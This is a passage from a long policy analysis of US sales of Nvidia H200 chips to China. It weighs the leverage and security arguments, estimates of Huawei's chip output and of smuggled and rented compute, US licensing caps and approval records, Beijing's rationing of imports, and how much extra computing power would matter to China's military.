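Supporters of chip sales can say that the PLA has enough chips, while ByteDance and Tencent do not. But then dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage over the two companies and none over the PLA. If the PLA does use American chips, Washington has leverage over it only because the claim that it had enough chips was wrong.

Supporters of sales can reply that leverage over China's civilian companies also gives Washington indirect leverage over the PLA, because the PLA adopts their models. If Washington stopped sales, the next generation of models would arrive later for everyone in China, including the PLA. This is true, but it assumes that civilian sales improve the models the PLA uses, which is the central claim of those who want a ban. China would get that improvement at once, while the United States would get only the option to slow later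 improvements. Selling makes sense if Washington is willing to stop sales later and China cannot replace the chips quickly.

A better reply doesn't depend on leverage over the PLA. If the PLA insists on Chinese hardware, its computing power depends in the long run on how good and how plentiful Huawei's chips become, so each order that Nvidia takes from Huawei slows the army's own supplier. The PLA's refusal to buy American chips no longer weakens the case for selling, because it makes Huawei the right target. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that Sacks had much the same aim. He said the H20 was not among the "latest and greatest" chips and that selling it would deprive Huawei.

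The reply holds only if Nvidia's sales take orders from Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales, at least until Huawei's output catches up with demand. This version of the argument therefore depends on whether licensed sales slow Chinese chipmaking.

The administration's own statements have not settled the question either. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security, then revealed that he had copied the passage word for word from the Trump administration.

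### Who profits

Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in May 2025, and that December he lobbied senators against a provision that would have limited Nvidia's sales there (The National, 2025). At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren told him that he had spent years raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

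His opponents have interests too. Dario Amodei opposes selling powerful chips to China, and the AI company he runs, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers. Mueller accuses a few big American companies of lobbying for the controls to protect themselves from foreign rivals. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

Nvidia earns the same from an H200 whether or not the buyer would otherwise have chosen Huawei, but the United States gains only when the sale replaces one of Huawei's. A policy built on the security argument would therefore try to license only those sales, and nobody in the administration has explained how officials would identify them. Huang's point about research funding is also weak for now, because H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

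### A year of licensed sales

Beijing began to undermine the policy within days of Trump announcing the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. On 12 December, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and sounded unsure that the plan would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Chinese restrictions then left Nvidia unable to sell all the H200s it had licences for, and the company took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year.

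Huang can fairly answer that nobody has yet tried selling on a large scale. But Beijing's refusal damages his argument more than a poor sales year would. His argument was that a ban would give Huawei a protected market, and Beijing can create one itself with import licences. Mueller draws the opposite conclusion. He cites China's $47 billion chip fund, set up in May 2024, as a sign that it wants self-sufficiency, and says US controls help it get there. But if Beijing is set on self-sufficiency anyway, permission to sell gives Washington little power to change that.

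The administration now seems content to keep the current chip restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

The case for selling would weaken further if Huawei's revenue and output grew just as fast in periods of large Nvidia sales as in periods without them, or if Chinese companies that bought H200s moved their software to Huawei's chips as quickly as companies that did not buy them. Proof that the PLA had received and used licensed chips would undercut the premises about rival hardware and about licences. On leverage, supporters have yet to name a concession that Beijing made because it feared losing American chips.

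## The case that chips decide little

Some analysts doubt that the number of American chips in China matters much. They argue that Chinese developers can do a lot with few chips, that the weapons China will field this decade do not depend on the most advanced AI, or that large institutions change too slowly for extra chips to make much difference. They thus disagree with both opponents of chip sales, who expect the sales to strengthen the PLA, and supporters, who expect them to hold back Huawei.

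Few of them hold all three opinions, and they disagree about policy. Some want to relax the existing controls, some want to add new kinds of controls, and some have taken no position on chips.

### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek's success made this argument popular. In early 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* pointed out that the company had reportedly trained its models with a fraction of the computing power used for some leading American ones. It also mentioned an unconfirmed suggestion that DeepSeek had more computing power than it disclosed.

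Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, developed the argument in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026). The paper argues that developers increasingly improve AI through more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running finished models. It attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic data (training data that other models generate). It adds that smuggling is hard to stop, and that countries also compete to put AI to use quickly, often with smaller models.

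Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and it does not conclude that the United States should sell freely. It wants to add limits on the compute available for training powerful models, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what those users can ask and how often. A developer would find this combination harder to get round than chip controls alone. But checks on cloud customers work only where a cooperative company hosts the model, so they would not affect a Chinese open-weight model running on the PLA's own servers.

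Better methods do not necessarily make chips less valuable. Suppose a new technique halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A company with 10,000 chips can now train a model that used to take 20,000, and each extra chip it buys also does the work of two. Heim and Pilz describe in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* how falling costs let more groups reproduce what AI can already do, while also helping the biggest spenders develop more advanced AI and keep their lead.

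Which effect matters more to an army depends on the task. A model that recognises tanks in drone video needs only a certain level of accuracy, and once efficient methods achieve it, more chips add little. A model that looks for flaws in an American network competes with whatever AI the defenders use to find and fix them. If both sides learn the same efficient methods, the side with more chips still has the advantage. The efficiency argument is therefore much stronger for tasks with a fixed standard than for direct contests.

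DeepSeek is also a weaker example than it first seemed. The company acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the restrictions began, according to an article in The Wire China. The article argues that scarce computing power may encourage efficiency but also limits how many experiments a company can run. It adds that if scarcity produced better AI, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blames gaps in the controls, including slow updates that let Chinese companies stockpile chips, and calls for smarter controls.

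Heim and Huang added in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that serious restrictions on AI chips started only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure. That defence was reasonable in early 2025, but three years after the restrictions started, supporters need to show that the controls have made a difference. Reports that Chinese models may be falling as much as nine months behind are the kind of evidence they need.

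### Weapons due this decade

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, told Nikkei Asia that the tighter controls Washington imposed in December 2024 would not stop technologies that were on track for 2027 (*China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say*, Defense Priorities, 2024). US intelligence agencies believe Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. Kavanagh thought the controls were probably aimed mainly at capabilities that would be ready in 2035.

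Warships and missiles take many years to develop, and engineers choose most of their electronics long before they enter service. Those electronics are often old. When the first controls came out in 2022, the military commentator Antony Wong Tong told the South China Morning Post that civilian chips were more advanced than military ones, and observers expected little immediate effect on Chinese arms production. Weapons can also be automated without frontier models. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on the institutions behind military automation, notes that many drones and other weapons already had fully automated engagement modes.

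But Kavanagh did not say that advanced AI was unimportant to the PLA. She thought the controls were aimed at AI that could process large amounts of information quickly, speed up battlefield responses and shorten weapons development. She also took no position on whether to sell chips. Her dates could even support withholding them, since a policy aimed at the armed forces of 2035 has to start years earlier.

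Her point about 2027 also applies better to ships and missiles than to software. A headquarters that already has servers can replace its language model far faster than a navy can replace a radar. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that the PLA's command and targeting systems require vast numbers of AI chips. Mulvenon (2025) said the PLA was already deploying these systems with a mix of Western and Chinese technology, and that industry leaders were wrong to claim the Chinese military did not need advanced American chips.

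In November 2026, the congressional commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, AsiaOne reported. This finding also counts against the idea that military AI can do without Nvidia chips. It is better evidence that the military wants these chips than that it needs them, because a buyer may ask for the best chip when a slower one would be enough.

### How fast institutions change

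Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they give the example of medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so somebody has to find ways to make the trials faster too.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds a similar pattern in history. He told Wang (2025), in the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the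 leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

If the same is true of the PLA, extra chips will do little until its units are ready to use better models. But Kapoor and colleagues were not writing about China or chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception to their theory. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) why armed forces may adopt AI faster than companies do. Armed forces fear falling behind a rival, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm from their mistakes, and secrecy protects them from criticism. He writes that with AI tools, the Israeli military went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day.

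Scott Sullivan's detailed examples come from the United States, Israel and Ukraine, so they show what armed forces can do with AI, but the PLA may be slower to adopt it. He also points out that outsiders cannot tell how accurate the Israeli systems were, so quick adoption does not show that an army uses AI well.

A delay in chips can hold back even a slow institution if it lasts longer than the institution needs to prepare. Suppose a PLA command needs three years to connect its sensors, organise its data and train its staff. It loses nothing if a model arrives after two years instead of one, because its staff would not be ready to use it at either point. But if the preparation takes only six months, the command loses every month it waits for the model after that. The PLA probably has units in both situations. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's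 Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds in procurement documents that the PLA is already deploying commercial Chinese models, and concludes that slowing their developers would also slow the PLA. A unit that already uses such a model may need little preparation for a better one.

### What a delay is worth

Many people who doubt that export controls can stop China accept that they slow it down. *Beyond Chips*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, compares chip controls to those the United States and its allies coordinated against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those controls delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not prevent it. The think tank would keep chip controls to delay China in the same way. The value of a delay, however, depends on how fast AI is improving.

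Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, make this argument in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or level off for a long time? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using AI widely while copying American advances?

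The answers produce eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, their advice on export controls is as follows:

| AI progress | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them | Almost useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
| Levels off, with uneven abilities | Still valuable for slowing China, if they do not hinder the spread of American AI abroad | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |

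Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman say much less about export controls for scenarios in which China is not racing. Kyle Chan's congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), suggests that China may not be. He says its policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for human-level general intelligence. But Sullivan and Feldman warn that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

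Mark MacCarthy used their framework to defend President Trump's decision to license the H200, a decision Jake Sullivan had called "nuts". In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026), MacCarthy argues that strict controls made sense when superintelligence seemed a few years away and only American chips could produce it. By February 2026, AI scaling seemed to him "to have hit a wall", so he concluded that continued controls would cost American companies a large market and gain the United States little.

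The claim that AI progress would stall has not held up. AI kept improving quickly through 2026, and even Kapoor and colleagues, who stress how slowly institutions change, wrote in November that it had made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. The US government has since restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, partly because of their advanced cyber capabilities, according to the American Action Forum. Superintelligence may still be far off, however. Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

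MacCarthy's conclusion would not necessarily follow even if progress did level off. He treats the choice as depending mainly on whether superintelligence is near, but Jake Sullivan and Feldman still see value in controls during a plateau if catching up is hard. Their advice depends at least as much on how easy copying is as on the prospect of superintelligence.

A temporary lead would be worth less if AI progress reached a plateau. If American models stopped improving, a Chinese developer nine months behind would reach the same level nine months later, and extra chips would then mostly allow more people to use the models. Slower progress would also give China more time to improve its own chips. This is one reason the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* considers it critical whether transformative AI arrives in two to three years or in a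 decade or more.

If progress is very fast, the same nine months could matter a great deal. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. At that speed, a country nine months behind would be missing seven and a half years of ordinary progress. That might be enough for one navy to find the other's submarines while its own stay hidden. The leading navy would still have to build and test the sensors, so delays at shipyards and factories could use up much of the lead.

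Demand for chips would probably be greater in this case too. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030.

People can support export controls without thinking superintelligence is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States always loses 1 unit of sales and influence by withholding chips, and gains 10 units if superintelligence is near and catching up is hard. Withholding is then worthwhile if the chance of that combination is above 10%. If there is a 50% chance that catching up is hard, the chance that superintelligence is near has to be above 20%. MacCarthy's argument therefore holds only if superintelligence is quite unlikely, while his opponents have to show that catching up is hard.

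Jake Sullivan and Feldman recommend policies that work in several scenarios and that a government can reverse. Washington cannot take back a chip after delivery, but it can refuse a sale this year and approve it next year. But refusing also has lasting effects if Chinese companies use the delay to move their software to Huawei's chips.

### Where the three views part

The dispute comes down to five factual questions:

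1. Quantity: how much computing power would exports add to what China already makes, smuggles and rents? Opponents of sales expect a large addition, while supporters expect American chips to replace some of Huawei's.
2. Yield: how much better do models become with more computing power? Chatham House thinks better methods can make up for much of a shortage, and Feith thinks scale matters more and more.
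3. Speed: how soon would better models follow from the chips, and how fast will AI be improving by then?
4. Access: can China's armed forces, police and intelligence services get the chips, or the models that civilian companies train on them? Supporters of sales trust licences to keep the chips from the military, and opponents do not.
5. Absorption: how long do these institutions need to put a better model to use? If the answer is many years, even a large sale may change little this decade.

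## How much computing power exports would add

Chinese companies get AI computing power from chips made in China, American chips they bought legally before each restriction, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in data centres abroad. The same H200 sales can look like a tripling of China's computing power or a modest increase, depending on how much of this supply an analyst counts.

### What Chinese factories make

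In January 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* that China would make AI chips equal to 390,000 Nvidia H200s that year. The estimate is based on two forecasts of Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H200. CNAS assumed that a 910D would match Nvidia's H100, which calculates as fast as an H200 but has less memory. The forecasts are thus equal to about 228,000 and 556,000 H200s, which average about 390,000.

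The lower forecast assumes that Huawei will run out of memory before it runs out of processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips packaged beside the processor. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's main memory maker, CXMT, had not reached mass production of HBM by April 2026, leaving the country with almost no domestic supply. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China overcame the HBM shortage.

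Some later estimates are higher. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and rate its newest chip, the Ascend 950, at half an H100. If every chip were a 950, the total would be about 750,000 H200-equivalents, nearly twice the CNAS figure, and any 910Cs in the mix would raise it. Somala and Bye still expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Feith gave Congress much lower figures in June, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H200s. The White House forecast is much higher, at a few million 910Cs. Three million would equal 2.3 million H200s, about three times the total implied by Epoch AI's figures.

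Huawei's past sales are an unreliable guide to how many AI chips Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs, which together have about as much computing power as 900,000 H200s. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million of the processor dies for these chips (a 910C uses two). It made them for Sophgo, a Chinese company that passed them to Huawei. Once Huawei has used up that stock, it depends on Chinese factories for all its processors.

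In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) checked some of these numbers against satellite pictures of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested that the site was running. They then matched the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation, and estimated that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

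Horinger had used only about 11% of all the 910Cs by August. This share matters because a national total can be spread across many clusters that are each too small to train a leading model. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one laboratory, and that national totals are a distraction.

### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies still own A100s, H800s and H20s that they bought when sales were legal. The H20s are useful for running models but add little to total processing power, since a million of them would have only as much as 150,000 H200s.

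Smuggled chips could add far more computing power, but their number is the least reliable figure in the baseline. SemiAnalysis's estimate works out to about a million H200-equivalents if all the chips were Hoppers, and about 1.7 million if they were all Blackwells. Known cases are tiny by comparison. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report. At eight chips a server, the deal would cover 256 chips, equivalent to about 640 H200s.

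Renting chips abroad has been simpler, and it was legal until November 2026. Chinese companies were using about a million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) by the Russian trade site ServerNews. If that is right, they rented more computing power in 2026 than Huawei was likely to make. The House Select Committee reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those chips have the computing power of about 83,000 H200s, as much as Cottier and Bye found at Horinger.

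### The rule on rented chips

In the summer of 2026, BIS studied how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The rule that followed in November works through the licences that exporters need to supply data centres with large Chinese customers, and it doesn't forbid a Malaysian company to rent to ByteDance.

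The rule's performance limit equals about 330 B200s, so ByteDance's cluster would be more than 100 times the limit. Splitting the cluster between two buildings would not avoid the rule, because the limit applies to linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads. The rule also covers a data centre that switches to Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Nvidia's own policy had been much looser. It had set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*), which could still leave nearly half of a very large data centre to Chinese customers.

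Operators that miss the licence deadline of 17 February 2027 "face future export restrictions". This threat is much weaker against an operator that doesn't want to buy more American chips, though such an operator may still need repairs and support. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may challenge them.

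B300 rental prices fell within days. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the head of Liquid Compute saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". The fall in prices suggests that operators expect to lose Chinese customers, but it doesn't show how many have left. If the rule works, it will take away up to a million H200-equivalents, far more than the 80,000 or so that licensed sales have added. That loss would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to press Beijing for permission to import H200s.

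### What the cap would allow

The January 2026 cap of half of American sales applies to each product separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). CNAS estimated what this would allow:

1. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. CNAS judged from the H200's launch date that two million of them were H200s.
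2. AMD had sold enough of its MI325X, the other chip that qualifies, to equal 97,000 H200s.
3. The United States has about 85% of the AI computing power outside China. If American customers bought the same share of these two chips, they have about 1.8 million H200-equivalents.
4. Half of that is about 890,000.

The second and third steps matter less than an assumption behind the whole list, that BIS would license only the two chips on which the government collects its 25%. If BIS instead licensed every chip that meets the technical limits, including the H100, CNAS estimates the total would be 2.3 million. The administration can also change the cap at any time.

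The 890,000 cap is a running total, not an annual allowance. American customers have mostly switched to newer chips, so their total H200 purchases, and therefore the cap, have almost stopped growing.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, estimates that exports at the cap would increase China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline, to about 3.5 times that baseline. If 890,000 H200s would add that much, the baseline can be no more than the equivalent of about 356,000 H200s. That is less than CNAS's estimate of a single year's domestic output, so the baseline cannot include the Huawei chips already in use, let alone the smuggled and rented ones. The IAPS figure is therefore best read as the increase in one year's new supply.

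The table compares the full cap with several baselines. The right-hand column does the same for 80,000 H200s, roughly what Nvidia has sold.

| Baseline | H200-equivalents | Full cap adds | 80,000 chips add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 output, implied by IAPS | 356,000 | 250% | 22% |
| 2026 output, CNAS | 390,000 | 228% | 21% |
| 2026 output, from Somala and Bye | 750,000 | 119% | 11% |
| 2026 output if Huawei makes three million 910Cs | 2.3 million | 39% | 3% |
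| Huawei chips sold by March 2026, plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.9–3.6 million | 25–31% | 2–3% |

The bottom row leaves out older Nvidia chips and those of smaller Chinese designers, so the true percentages for the whole stock are probably even lower. If the November rule ended all renting, the full cap would add 34–47% to the remaining stock. Annual output is the right comparison for judging how much faster China's supply would grow. The whole stock is more informative about what Chinese companies could do with the chips, and even the full cap would add a lot to it without coming close to tripling it.

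Exports would be a larger change for any single company. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent would give it nearly twice Horinger's computing power. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026. By November, Colossus 2 had grown to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by Cottier and Bye's figures, so the same purchase would have matched only a quarter of it. CNAS accepts that the American lead would widen under a fixed quantity of exports if US computing power kept tripling every year. It worries more that Washington would go on to license Blackwell chips.

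Exports also affect how much computing power Americans get. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has campaigned against H200 sales, argues that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported, because the same factory capacity could make newer and faster chips. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive described its advanced capacity as about three times short of demand. The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert that capacity, but CNAS considers it impossible to certify this credibly in such a tight market. Any loss of American computing power would narrow the US lead, but it wouldn't change what China can do with the chips it receives.

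### From 3.4 million requests to 80,000 chips

In November 2026 Chairman Mast used a power under the export control law to publish normally confidential licence records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number. That is about a quarter of the requests, but within about 1% of CNAS's estimate of the cap. If that estimate is right, BIS took under six months to approve almost all the chips its rule allowed.

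Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon list. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31% of the total. Some were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and listing does not ban the sale of chips. McGuire, who opposes the sales, called it astonishing that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" went to listed companies (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). But the records cover only approvals, and on 11 May the chips were still "approved, not shipped".

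H200 shipments to China were slow to start. In December 2025 Nvidia was preparing to deliver up to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China*. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn 2026), given to the USCC, recounts that Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any. Reuters found in May that the US had cleared about ten companies to buy the chips but that none had received any. By July, Kessler said, there had been "very few" shipments, but Reuters later learned that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

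Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October equals 69,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Eight companies with 10,000 chips each would have 80,000. Nvidia therefore took until the autumn to sell about as many chips as it had hoped to deliver by February, and it then stopped shipping.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested from BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | over 3.4 million |
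| Allowed by the cap, as CNAS estimated it | about 890,000 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 |
| Authorised by Beijing for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | 400,000 |
| Made by Nvidia for China, according to the Institute for Progress | about 250,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia, inferred from its revenue | about 80,000 |
| Installed and running | unknown |

The records end in May, so they leave out later approvals. They include AMD's chips, but AMD has not disclosed how many it delivered. If Nvidia did make 250,000 H200s for China and has not sold the remaining chips elsewhere, it could ship well over 100,000 soon after both governments agreed. Nvidia told investors that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of its total revenue. Its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was already $57 billion, so that share is worth at least $5.4 billion, more than twice its H200 sales. The other revenue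 from these customers could come from gaming cards and car processors, or from chips for data centres abroad that serve Chinese developers.

### Why Beijing discouraged the purchases

Beijing has rationed H200s without formally banning them. In January 2026, according to CNAS, customs authorities reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary and discussed exemptions for research and universities. Planning and industry officials had already asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and why, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. The government then authorised 400,000 for the three companies. It also considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with every order.

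*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's study of Chinese commentary for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes the debate behind this policy. Supporters of buying US chips say that Chinese companies have enough ideas and engineers but too little computing power, which slows training and limits how many people can use the models. Opponents answer that Washington could cut off supply again, as it did with the H20 after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening the rules could not restore trust.

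Opponents also fear that Nvidia would take the customers Chinese chipmakers need to improve. An interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that Nvidia uses its CUDA software to lock buyers in and called for Chinese developer tools to replace it. Others distrust the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied. Chinese writers give dependence on American technology as one of the main reasons for refusing the chips, while Huang, Sacks and Lutnick present that dependence as an advantage for America.

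Published commentary shows how officials justify a policy, which may differ from why they chose it. CNAS suspected that Beijing was also preserving leverage for a summit planned for April. Still, Beijing's behaviour fits the commentary well. It has accepted shortages to protect Chinese producers and let in foreign chips where Chinese ones perform worst. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better."

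In 2026, Beijing limited the added computing power more tightly than Washington did. A higher American cap, or a somewhat lower one, would have changed little. But a country that allows chip imports only for its greatest needs gets more from each chip than average figures would indicate.

### Do sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

The chip shortage in China suggests that Huawei can usually sell every chip it makes. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that exporting H200s would add to China's total supply of chips and would probably do little to slow its domestic chip industry. The case for selling assumes that H200s would instead take sales from Huawei.

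Beijing also protects Huawei's orders. Besides its purchasing rule for data centres, it has put Chinese chips on official procurement lists and supports its chipmakers with as much as $70 billion in subsidies, according to Wang and Delach. If an imported H200 did take an order from Huawei, officials could make up for the lost order by raising the domestic quota.

Even a large drop in Huawei's sales would take a long time to offset the computing power China gained from the exports. An H200 provides as much computing power as 1.3 Ascend 910Cs, so Huawei would have to sell about 1.2 million fewer 910Cs to offset exports at the full cap, which is more than it had sold in total by March 2026. The case for selling therefore has to be that exports would slow the growth of Chinese chipmaking in later years. Suppose they permanently cut Huawei's output by a tenth, starting from 750,000 H200-equivalents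 a year. If output were otherwise flat, the lost production would take about 12 years to offset China's gain. If output were otherwise doubling every year, it would take only four, because the same percentage cut would remove more chips each year.

That growth, however, depends more on chipmaking machines than on customers. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei is making chips larger, linking thousands of them together and planning to stack circuits, but its AI chips will not use stacking until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire likewise calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the total computing power of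 its output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

If American sales held Huawei back, its progress should have slowed when they were allowed and quickened when they stopped. The record does not show this clearly:

- Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and mostly did. Beijing had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2015.
- After the first controls, Chinese chipmakers bought foreign equipment in bulk. China's share of sales of one important type of lithography machine by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.
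- While the H20 was on sale in 2024 and early 2025, Huawei prepared to expand. It was reportedly aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.
- After the H20 halt of April 2025, Huawei's sales of the 910C grew quickly, but partly with dies that TSMC had made.
- After Trump approved the H200, Alibaba brought out a training chip of its own, the Zhenwu 810E. In September 2026, weeks after the first reported H200 deliveries, Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips.

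The rush for equipment after 2022 and the research Hale reported on Chinese suppliers that gained from the controls both support Huang's view that restrictions push China to build its own industry. But Washington restricted chips and chipmaking tools at the same time, and buyers may have stockpiled tools because they expected to lose access to them. The H200 period is also a poor test of Huang's view, since 80,000 chips were too few to take much business from Huawei. No period of open sales has made Beijing relax its drive for self-sufficiency. A lack of tools and memory has limited Huawei most so far, and Washington can keep restricting both whether or not it sells H200s.

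## What additional computing power buys

Several large Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s. A developer can use chips like these in four ways:

1. Larger training runs. The developer can give a model more parameters, more training data or both. In this first stage, known as pre-training, the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its general knowledge.
2. Reinforcement learning. After pre-training, the model attempts tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems and software repairs, and further training reinforces whatever led to good results. This takes many chips because the model has to make a huge number of attempts.
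3. Experiments. Researchers try out designs and training methods on a small scale before they spend months of computing time on one of them.
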